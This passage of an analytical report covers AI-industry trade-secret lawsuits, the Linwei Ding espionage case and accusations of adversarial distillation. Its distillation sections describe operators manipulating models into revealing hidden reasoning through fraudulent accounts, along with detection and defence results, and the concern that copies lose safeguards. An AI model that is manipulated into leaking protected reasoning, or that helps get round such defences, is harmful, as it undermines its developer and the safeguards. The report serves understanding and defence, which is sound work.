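One was knowledge. OpenAI's continued interest in Li could show that it had induced him to reveal secrets only if it knew, or had reason to know, that he was revealing them. xAI argued that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential". OpenAI's engineers would then have had to understand that the word referred to xAI's information, and not to the confidentiality agreement that Li had with OpenAI about the recruitment process. They would also have had to realise that the material was a trade secret and not merely sensitive. Each inference had an innocent alternative, and xAI offered no facts to exclude it. A chain like this is weaker than it looks. If each of the three inferences had a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently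 of the others, all three would be right only about a third of the time. (Lin did not put numbers on them.)

The other fault would have defeated the claim even if OpenAI had known. xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received what Li presented, and Lin held that acquiring a secret requires active conduct. Someone who listens while a candidate volunteers his employer's secrets is a passive recipient and is not liable unless they do something more, though the candidate may be. A different ruling, Lin wrote, would "potentially expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

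This reasoning protects honest employers, but it also lets a rival hear a valuable idea in an interview without becoming liable for having heard it. However, using a secret can also be misappropriation, depending on what the user knows at the time. A company that learns from a lawsuit that a technique may have been stolen can no longer easily plead ignorance if it later uses the technique, even if it wins the lawsuit.

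Lin did not decide whether Li had revealed anything, because she only had to consider what would follow if he had. Her dismissal therefore ruled on xAI's complaint. No court has examined the evidence and found OpenAI innocent, though the company may well be.

xAI gave notice on 13 July that it would appeal. On the same day OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees. Under the test that applies in California, OpenAI had to show that the claim was objectively specious, meaning that it had no real substance, and that xAI had brought it in bad faith. OpenAI said that it had written to xAI before the lawsuit to ask for any factual basis, and that xAI had sued without engaging. It also pointed out that Musk had posted about the case before OpenAI's lawyers had received a copy. xAI replied that it had evidence of former employees taking confidential information, as reported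 by Clough (2026), in *XAI Fights OpenAI's $1 Million Trade Secrets Fee Bid*. On 30 September the court refused to award the fees. It ruled that the allegations had fallen short but were not objectively specious, according to Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*.

### Apple against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, less than a month after xAI's defeat. It also sued io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI bought in 2025, and two former Apple employees, the engineer Chang Liu and Tang Tan, who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. The secrets in this case concern consumer devices and their manufacture, so the case reveals little about the spread of AI methods. It does test how far a frontier laboratory may go when it recruits.

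Unlike xAI's case, Apple's alleges active acquisition. Apple says Liu kept a company laptop, found a software bug that let him into its file servers after he left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. "LOL, I found out I can access the (network storage), so funny," he allegedly wrote to a colleague still at Apple. According to Apple's account in The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*, she helped him get more information and later joined OpenAI.

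Apple cites an internal document as evidence that Tan and his colleagues knew about employees' confidentiality obligations. The document, which is for managers and marked "Need to Know", describes Apple's security checks on departing staff. Apple says that Tan and his colleagues passed it to recruits before they resigned. The document refers to the confidentiality obligations, so anyone who circulated it would find it hard to claim ignorance of them.

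Apple also alleges that Tan used its internal code names to ask candidates about unreleased products in interviews, and told them to bring actual parts, such as batteries and logic boards, for "show and tell". One candidate reportedly said he hadn't known that people could take those from the office. Apple further alleges that OpenAI or io got one of Apple's suppliers to carry out a secret metal-finishing technique by misleading the supplier into thinking that Apple had agreed.

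OpenAI and both men deny the allegations. They say Apple monitored Liu's personal messages without authorisation after he left. OpenAI can also cite *Hooked Media*, in which Apple successfully defended its own right to hire people who know a competitor's business.

Apple has had more success in court than xAI. On 13 October a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents sooner and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken" (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). At a hearing the next day, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues and agreed to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices.

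Apple has since said that the court "ordered" OpenAI to stop using its information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* describes a voluntary concession, which Davila can enforce. OpenAI's promise is not an admission that it has the secrets, and Davila's remark indicated how he would probably rule on a temporary measure. Davila also called Apple's proposal to inspect every device and repository containing its secrets a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer replied that OpenAI had only "a few bad apples" among its 400 recruits. The 14 employees are about 3 or 4 per cent of the 400.

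OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November 2026, accusing Apple of encouraging staff to use personal devices and accounts for work and then making it difficult to separate the two when they leave. OpenAI argues that this lets Apple accuse almost any departing employee of theft. It also accuses Apple of threatening suppliers that work for both companies.

OpenAI's most specific counterclaim concerns a man who left Apple for OpenAI, stayed six months and went back. OpenAI says he sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. It suggests, "given the timing", that he may have joined OpenAI to steal documents. Timing alone did not help xAI, which pointed to eight employees leaving at about the same time, but OpenAI also alleges the file transfers and the presentation. Apple said in October that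 its investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* reports that Apple calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case, and gives the trial date as 19 July 2027.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The clearest finding of theft comes from the criminal case against Linwei Ding, who was a software engineer at Google and worked on the systems that run its AI supercomputers. Prosecutors said that in 2022 and 2023 he uploaded thousands of pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, including designs for Google's AI chips and for the software that makes thousands of chips work together. During the same period he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted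 him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. Each espionage count carries a maximum of 15 years in prison, and each theft count a maximum of ten.

Prosecutors had to convince the jury beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than in a civil case, but they did not have to prove that anyone had built anything with the files. A person commits economic espionage by taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that it will benefit a foreign government or a body connected with one. A conviction therefore does not necessarily mean that a competitor gained from the secrets taken from Google.

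According to the indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection for more than a year.

### What lawsuits bring to light and what they miss

Lawsuits expose recruitment details that companies rarely publish. In its answer to xAI's complaint, OpenAI confirms that its recruiter sometimes used the encrypted messaging app Signal to talk to a candidate, that Fraiture signed a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI before his interviews, and that OpenAI made him an offer five days after his scheduled visit. These facts are credible because OpenAI's lawyers stated them formally to a court, and most of them are harmless.

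The allegations of theft depend on what the former employer can see. xAI could examine Li's work laptop, and Apple had messages and access records, but neither could see directly what happened to the information at OpenAI. The law firm Beck Reed Riden, in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, asks how xAI could have proved that a stolen file or method had shaped a frontier model. The court never reached this question because Lin dismissed xAI's claims. An outsider cannot simply read a training method off a model's weights, and a rival that improves after hiring someone may have found the method independently. Proof would probably have to come from the rival's code, experiment records and internal messages. In a hardware case, a plaintiff can also take apart a finished product or question a supplier.

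Lawsuits mainly involve the clumsier transfers, in which departing staff copy files and so leave traces. A method carried in memory leaves none, and even if a former employer learns that an engineer has passed one on, a jury may regard what she knows as skill.

Many disputes never become public. A company may decide not to sue because it would have to identify the secret in enough detail to prove its case, reveal to investors that it had lost something, and alarm its remaining staff. If it has hired from the same competitor, it may also expect a countersuit. Companies that do sue can settle before a judge or jury decides the facts, usually on confidential terms. Courts let parties seal filings that describe the secrets, so outsiders often learn that somebody took "source code" but not whether it mattered. Even less is public when a dispute goes to private arbitration. The former xAI finance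 executive made his claims about unlawful conduct there in an arbitration demand, so the public has only OpenAI's summary of them.

For these reasons the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of leaks. It may also rise because companies have become more willing to sue. Publicity can also make the problem look worse than it is, because a complaint gets more attention than a dismissal nine months later.

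### Whether lawsuits discourage people from leaving

OpenAI argued from the start that xAI's case was "designed to generate publicity to bully and threaten" former employees and discourage others from following them. As evidence, it said that xAI had named several people in its complaint without accusing them of wrongdoing, had waited five days to serve the complaint, and had never asked for an emergency order against OpenAI despite claiming to be in imminent danger. These points give the argument some support, since a company that mainly wanted its code back would presumably have acted faster.

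However, OpenAI benefits from this argument, since it wants to hire from both xAI and Apple. It has also used the argument against two very different lawsuits. When xAI sued, OpenAI complained that xAI had ignored its requests for information, whereas Apple says OpenAI never responded to the concerns it raised in February 2026, five months before suing. Davila's remark that he was highly likely to grant an injunction also suggests that he saw substance in Apple's complaint. A lawsuit with merit can still frighten people, and the company that files it may intend that too.

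The court's refusal to award OpenAI legal fees doesn't show whether xAI acted in bad faith. To recover fees, OpenAI had to prove both that xAI's claim was specious and that xAI had acted in bad faith, and it failed to prove the first.

A lawsuit can deter staff even if the employer loses. OpenAI's request for about $1 million covered only part of its costs, which a company of its size can easily afford. An engineer who has to defend herself can't easily afford such costs, and her new employer may withdraw its offer, as OpenAI did with Li. Honest employees also face some of this risk, because someone whose work files are mixed with family photographs in a personal account may not be able to show that she kept nothing. OpenAI accuses Apple of creating this situation.

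It is not known whether many people have stayed in their jobs for this reason. More than 400 Apple employees had moved to OpenAI before Apple sued in July 2026, and OpenAI put the number at 400 in a November filing. Both figures are too rough to show whether departures slowed in between. A better test would measure how resignations changed after a lawsuit, both at the company that sued and at similar companies that did not. It would also have to separate people who decided not to leave from people who left but were more careful about what they took, because discouraging theft is a legitimate purpose of the law.

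## Copying a rival's model through its outputs

A company can also learn from a competitor without hiring anyone, through distillation. This means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Since January 2025, American laboratories have repeatedly accused competitors, most of them Chinese, of distilling their models without permission. The accusers have published large figures but little supporting evidence.

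### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Suppose that after "The soup was", the teacher gives "hot" a probability of 60 per cent, "cold" 30 per cent and "salty" 10 per cent, while the student gives them 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to match all three numbers. The developer measures the mismatch with a formula called a loss:

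L = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. In the example, L is 0.99. Its minimum is 0.90, reached when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training changes the student's weights slightly to reduce L, and repeats this for an enormous number of tokens.

The small probabilities are useful too, because they show the student which other continuations are reasonable. Developers therefore often use a setting called temperature to flatten both sets of probabilities before comparing them. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 60, 30 and 10 per cent become about 47, 33 and 19, so "salty" counts for more.

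A public interface usually returns only the text, so a competitor sees the word "hot" but not its 60 per cent probability. The competitor can still train the student on the teacher's answers as it would on any other text, by reducing −ln q("hot"), which is 0.92 here. Over many samples the teacher writes "hot" six times in ten, "cold" three times and "salty" once, so this simpler loss averages to L. The competitor needs more text than it would with the probabilities, but it does not need the teacher's weights or code.

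A developer can also use a strong rival model to grade its own model's work in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its better attempts, so the developer needs a way to judge them. The rival model can also invent the tasks.

Distillation takes resources and does not make the student an exact copy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and how much computing power the developer has for training.

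### Why chains of thought are worth more than answers

If a teacher model answers only "408" when asked for 17 × 24, a student model trained on that answer learns one fact. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the two add up to 408, the student can learn a method that works for other numbers. On a hard programming task, the chain of thought may also show which approaches the teacher tried and abandoned. Laboratories therefore have a commercial reason to hide the chain of thought, although this also hides it from outside safety reviewers.

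OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a test of how much a student model gains from a teacher's hidden reasoning. OpenAI trained one copy of the student on the teacher's exact reasoning and another on what users normally see: final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. The tasks involved coding and defensive cybersecurity.

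After the first round of training, the student model with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only when the students could use the most computing power tested, and fell behind when they had less, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of skills useful in cyberattacks. The mixed result supports a modest version of that conclusion, but it also suggests that ordinary visible output, which no laboratory can withhold from its customers, is good training material.

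### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used services that resell access to American models.

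Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges. The last column of the table assumes 2,000 tokens for each one.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | 0.3 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, tool use, coding, computer vision | 6.8 billion |
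| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 26 billion |

On the same assumption, 16 million exchanges contain 32 billion tokens. If a large model's initial training uses 15 trillion tokens, the copied text would equal about 0.2 per cent of that. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the copied text would cost $480,000, which is very little for a company that trains such models.

The text could matter despite its small percentage, because a developer would probably use it after the initial training, when far fewer examples can change how a model behaves. The estimate could also be badly off. Long coding sessions might average 10,000 tokens, which would raise the total to 160 billion. But a developer would not train on everything it collected. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, points out that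 most distillation uses many tokens to clean up existing data and obtain a few good ones.

According to Interconnects, distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster, but the likely impact of these three campaigns is very mixed. DeepSeek's use was quite small, at about 1 per cent of the exchanges, and Interconnects says Anthropic probably listed the company first because it is the best-known Chinese AI company in the United States. However, Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers, and a grade can be valuable even if it is only one token long. Interconnects also notes that outsiders don't know how much the three companies used Claude or other American models undetected.

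Anthropic admits that it cannot measure the benefit precisely. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in an interview for Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but he was much more certain that the copying had happened.

The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, over a period that Klein said lasted weeks to months. A busy programmer could easily send that many. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar requests about the same narrow skill.

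Anthropic used internet addresses, payment methods, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same behaviour to link the traffic to particular companies. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That would be odd for unrelated customers who shared a reseller, but outsiders can't check the claim because only Anthropic can see the traffic.

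In a letter to two US senators on 10 June, Anthropic also accused actors linked to Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Alibaba, of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) dates the activity from 22 April to 5 June, which works out at an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day. If the figures are right, one company had more exchanges with Claude in six and a half weeks than the three companies in the February report combined, after Anthropic had announced stronger defences.

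In September Anthropic said that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. In October Anthropic said that Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu, had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model.

### OpenAI's accusations

OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of distillation in early 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model performed surprisingly well for its cost, and repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to the US Congress. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* covers the memo and a complaint from Google, which counted more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model in a single campaign. Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive advantage.

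OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, gave a more detailed account. OpenAI noticed the first activity, at a low volume, on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw more than 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It then found related requests from a group of more than 15,000 users, and says it had stopped the campaign completely by 28 July. The operators manipulated the models into repeating hidden reasoning in a form that users could read, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

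OpenAI's 16,000 requests and Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are counts of different things. Anthropic's figure covers ordinary-looking use of Claude over weeks or months, whereas OpenAI's covers attempts over two days to obtain text that the company had hidden. OpenAI said only that the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not reveal the success rate, which models the operators had targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

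OpenAI said it did not know whether all the operators belonged to one group, and it attributed only a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. That association could mean that Moonshot's management ordered the work or that staff or contractors acted on their own. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution. When he asked for more information, the company declined "for security reasons".

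The dates also limit what the campaign could have achieved. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI's models helped to train Moonshot's Kimi K3, and reports that Moonshot released the model on 16 July. The campaign peaked eight days later, so the reasoning that operators extracted at the peak cannot have shaped K3 as first released. Only the low-volume activity in early July could have, and it would have come very late in the model's development. Moonshot could have used the later material for another model.

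Independent researchers confirmed the weakness. They had tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, recovered hidden reasoning from them and reported the problem to the companies. Tom's Hardware identifies their paper as *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* and says the attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report. The paper supports OpenAI's account of what was possible but does not help establish who did it.

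In November OpenAI said that it had found several campaigns during 2026 and that it acted against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts each week. It again named DeepSeek, as well as people linked to Moonshot.

Reports that somebody has copied GPT-6 Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, rest on unnamed sources and deserve less weight than either company's published accusations. Two findings show that such copying was technically possible, but neither is evidence that a rival did it. In OpenAI's own tests, one kind of attack recovered the model's hidden reasoning about half the time under its original safeguards. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a study in which researchers could still extract reasoning from the model through outside companies that host it.

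### How well the new defences work

On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting between a tenth and a hundredth as many tokens of Claude's reasoning as before. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards wrongly flag less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate use. If that rate applies to requests, ten million legitimate requests would produce fewer than 10,000 false alarms.

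Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers switched to methods it did not recognise, their tokens would disappear from the count and its defences would look more effective than they were.

OpenAI avoided this problem by attacking its own models. It used six other models to invent attacks and adapt them to the target's responses. When they tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request, the success rate fell from 54 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. When they tried to recover reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. At the first pair of rates, the operators' 16,000 requests in July would have succeeded about 8,600 times under the old safeguards and 32 times under the new ones. Human attackers may think of methods that the six models did not.

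Brundage doubted that companies could prevent distillation without making their products less useful. These results suggest that he was too pessimistic about hidden reasoning, provided the laboratories' own figures are reliable, but they do not contradict him about visible answers. US agencies recommend that laboratories change a model's responses when they suspect malicious distillation. A customer wrongly suspected of it would then get a worse product and might never find out why.

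### An American admission

Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. This is stronger evidence than a competitor's accusation, because he was speaking under oath about his own company and had no obvious reason to invent it. It also shows that Chinese labs are not the only ones that distill rivals' models. Seven months earlier, xAI had sued OpenAI, accusing it of taking xAI's secrets.

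The word "partly" leaves open how much of xAI's training material came from OpenAI, which models xAI trained on it, and whether the copied text made those models noticeably better.

Musk's testimony also affects how to read the other accusations. American laboratories have investigated Chinese companies in detail and published the results, so their accusations reflect whom they chose to name more than who distils most. The laboratories have commercial and political reasons to concentrate on China. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow Chinese AI.

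Anthropic uses its findings to defend limits on chip exports. It argues that observers wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as proof that the limits have failed, when that progress depends "in significant part" on copying American models. It adds that large-scale copying also requires advanced chips. Both points may be true, but Anthropic has not shown how much of any Chinese model's performance came from Claude. Without that measurement, the argument is hard to test, because its supporters can attribute almost any Chinese success to copying.

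### What governments and the accused companies say

The US government adopted the laboratories' view during 2026. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote of coordinated campaigns that "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". In late July he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's models. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning about six Chinese companies.

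Kratsios did not publish the information about Moonshot, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government has confirmed Anthropic's accusation or only repeated it. An intelligence agency may have evidence that a laboratory lacks, such as intercepted messages, but it may also have relied on what the laboratories told it.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the claims had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique. The American laboratories agree that it is widely used, and Anthropic calls it legitimate in general. The ministry's description of the technique does not address their objections, which are to the false accounts, the evasion of regional restrictions and the use of one company's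 outputs to build a competing product.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, but two months later OpenAI attributed part of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot's denial does not rule out all distillation, because a company could train most of a model independently, add some copied examples and still say truthfully that it had not created the model by distillation.

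DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published Anthropic's February accusations, and Z.ai did not immediately reply to Reuters in October. Journalists often give companies only a few hours to comment, so readers can infer little from the lack of replies.

### What outsiders can check

The companies making the accusations hold the logs. Anthropic said it was publishing its February report "to make the evidence available", but it published totals, descriptions, conclusions and one prompt that only approximates the real ones. Without the logs, outside researchers cannot recount the accounts, look for innocent explanations or test whether the same method would also have flagged a university or a large software company.

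Laboratories have good reasons to withhold details, since distillers could use a full explanation to avoid detection, and the logs contain customers' data. An independent auditor could examine the logs confidentially and report whether they support the attributions.

Laboratories share some information with one another about attempts to copy their models. Anthropic sends technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. OpenAI reported its July findings to the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI also gives other providers indicators of suspicious activity. The companies cooperate on this, even though they guard their training methods from each other, because a network that one company bans can move to another.

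Sharing data about suspected copying makes it easier to detect, but the resulting accusations may not be independent. Suppose Anthropic links a set of internet addresses to Moonshot and sends the list to OpenAI, which then finds the same addresses in its own logs. OpenAI has learned that the same network used its models, but it has not independently confirmed that the network belongs to Moonshot. If Anthropic's attribution is wrong, so is OpenAI's. Accusations from several companies are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, unless each company made its attribution separately.

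A model suspected of being trained on a rival's outputs can also be evidence, and anyone can examine it if its weights are public. But similar outputs prove little by themselves. The internet contains a great deal of text generated by ChatGPT and Claude, so a laboratory may train on it without querying either model. A model may call itself ChatGPT just because its training data included such text. Laboratories also train on many of the same books, websites and programming problems, which leads their models to produce similar outputs.

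Hidden reasoning is a better test because much less of it is public. In another study described by TecnoAndroid, researchers gave Kimi K3 1 per cent of a passage of reasoning recovered from Claude Opus 4.8. K3's reasoning and answer then moved clearly towards Claude's style and vocabulary. The researchers also found that some passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning were up to about a million times easier to extract from K3 than from the most similar model.

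This is the most specific public evidence against Moonshot, because an ordinary resemblance in style would not easily produce such a gap. But a ratio can mislead when both probabilities are tiny. If the other model had a one in a trillion chance of producing a passage, a model a million times likelier to produce it would still have only a one in a million chance. The result also does not show how the text reached K3. Moonshot may have collected it, bought it from a data supplier or found it in a public collection.

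Researchers can measure the error rate of a method for tracing a model's teacher by testing it on student models they trained themselves. But the chance that a flagged model was distilled also depends on how common distillation is. Suppose a method detects 90 per cent of distilled models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If 50 models in 100 are distilled, it flags 45 of them and two or three others, so about 95 per cent of the flagged models are distilled. If only ten are distilled, it flags nine of them and four or five others, and the figure falls to 67 per cent.

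The error rate in an experiment may also be lower than in real cases. A commercial model may have learned from several teachers, including older versions of itself, and its developer may have rewritten the copied text. A method that has to choose from a list of candidate teachers will give a wrong answer if the real one is missing.

### Whether copies lose their safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI say that adversarial distillation is dangerous as well as unfair, because the student can gain a teacher's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, since a student learns from the examples its developer collects, and a developer who wants programming skill has no reason to collect refusals to help with cyberattacks. Some safeguards are also separate programs that check requests and answers, and a student cannot learn those from the text of harmless answers.

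OpenAI's experiment bears on the first half of this claim. A model that learns to find software flaws from harmless defensive examples may also get better at attacking software, and exact reasoning sometimes increased the gain. Anthropic's more general statement, that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards, is a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to compare how often distilled models and independently trained models of similar ability refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's February account doesn't include such a comparison.

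The student's developer can also add its own safeguards. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those topics. If so, DeepSeek was willing to work on restrictions that mattered to it or to the Chinese government, but these may not reduce the risk of a biological attack.

Users can strip the safety training out of any open-weight model, whether or not it was distilled. Distillation makes this problem worse to the extent that it gives such models abilities they would otherwise have gained later or not at all. The size of that effect depends on how much distillation contributes to the models' abilities, which Klein said Anthropic could not quantify precisely.

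The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) makes a stronger argument, that each generation of American models that Chinese developers distil gives them a lasting gain just as AI may be about to speed up AI research. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. If a model can help to build its successor, a small amount of copied skill could have larger effects later. That would justify acting before anyone can measure the damage, but it would also make the damage easy to exaggerate.

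### Hypocrisy and the law

Critics find it odd that AI companies complain about copying. The Decoder mocked Google and OpenAI for objecting to "data theft". Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books in bulk from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book for roughly 500,000 works.

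The comparison weakens the laboratories' moral claim to own what their models learned from other people's writing. The distillers may even have paid for access through resellers, whereas the authors received nothing until they sued. But hypocrisy does not affect whether Anthropic's logs are accurate or whether copies are less safe. The laboratories' case is also stronger in one respect, because users of Claude accept terms that forbid distillation, while most authors never had a contract with Anthropic.

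Copyright offers a laboratory little help, because American law protects only works by human authors and a model wrote the answers. Contract law therefore gives the laboratory its clearest claim, but to pursue it the laboratory would have to identify people who had used false names, show that they had accepted the terms and, for most of the accused companies, enforce a judgment in China.

Trade-secret law gives little protection to visible answers, because the laboratory provides them to any customer and the law allows reverse engineering. It fits hidden reasoning better, because the owner has encrypted it and the operators obtained it by manipulating the model. OpenAI's term "protected reasoning" would suit a trade-secret claim. A court would still have to decide whether misleading a model counts as improper means, and whether reasoning that thousands of users could extract was ever properly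 secret.

In June 2026, when Anthropic was asking the government for help against Alibaba, export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026). They mainly restricted chips and the direct transfer of weights, but the developer of a student model needs only text from the rival's model. The Center for Data Innovation, a research institute, concludes that existing American laws offer some tools but will probably not stop large campaigns with state backing.

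The legal obstacles are lower between American companies. If xAI accepted OpenAI's terms of service, OpenAI could sue it for breach of contract in the United States and use Musk's testimony as evidence. OpenAI would still have to prove what the breach had cost it, which would mean working out how much of a model's performance came from copied answers.

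## Disputes over credit for techniques and discoveries

A developer whose model is copied through its outputs has logs of the copier's queries. People who think an AI company has used their idea without credit usually have less evidence, often only two finished pieces of work that look alike. Four questions help to judge such a complaint.

1. Who had the idea first?
2. Did the later party have access to it, for example through a publication, a conversation or a model's training data?
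3. How specific is the similarity? Two works may share a general strategy, which proves little, or the same odd mistake, which is hard to put down to chance.
4. How likely was the later party to find the idea independently?

Bayes' rule shows how the answers combine:

odds of copying after comparing the works = odds before × P(similarity if copied) / P(similarity if independent)

Nobody can copy work they had no way of seeing, so the odds of copying depend on access even before the two works are compared. Suppose the later party did have access, and the odds of copying start at 1 to 4. If the similarity between the works would appear in 80 per cent of copied works and 40 per cent of independent ones, the odds rise to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 per cent. If it would appear in only 1 per cent of independent works, the odds rise to 20 to 1, or 95 per cent. These numbers are invented, and in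 real disputes people mostly disagree about whether the figure for independent works is nearer 40 per cent or 1 per cent.

If the later party certainly reused published work, the remaining question is whether it gave credit.

### Models reused without acknowledgement

In November 2023 a model from 01.AI, an eight-month-old Chinese start-up valued at $1 billion, topped a ranking of open-source AI systems. The Japan Times reported that the company's founder, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had presented the model as an alternative to ones such as Meta's LLaMA, although it used some of LLaMA's technology. Developers who opened the model's files found LLaMA's architecture with two components renamed. 01.AI acknowledged the overlap and said it would restore the original names.

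Meta developed the LLaMA architecture first, 01.AI had access to it, and 01.AI's model matched it too closely for independent rediscovery to be plausible. But 01.AI had trained its model on new data, and an architecture is only a model's design. LLaMA's architecture is itself based on Google's Transformer. The complaint was therefore that 01.AI had not acknowledged LLaMA, and the renamed components made the omission look worse.

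In 2024 three developers in the United States, two of them Stanford undergraduates, faced a more serious accusation. Their model, Llama3-V, could interpret images as well as text. The Information reported allegations that they had copied parts of it from MiniCPM, a model by OpenBMB, a laboratory founded by Tsinghua University and the Beijing start-up ModelBest. MiniCPM's developers said that Llama3-V could read characters on ancient bamboo slips at Tsinghua, even though they had scanned and labelled the images themselves and had not released them. Llama3-V also made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The two students apologised and withdrew their model.

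The similarity is very specific, since a team without OpenBMB's data or weights is very unlikely to have acquired both that skill and its errors. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wondered whether that weekend had ended "blind trust" in the field. He was not objecting to reuse in general, since he had worked on SigLIP, a model that OpenBMB had used to build its own.

In July 2025, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The group measured how widely the weights vary within each layer and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied basing its model on another company's. The correlation is persuasive only if independently trained models score much lower, and showing that would require comparing many models with known histories.

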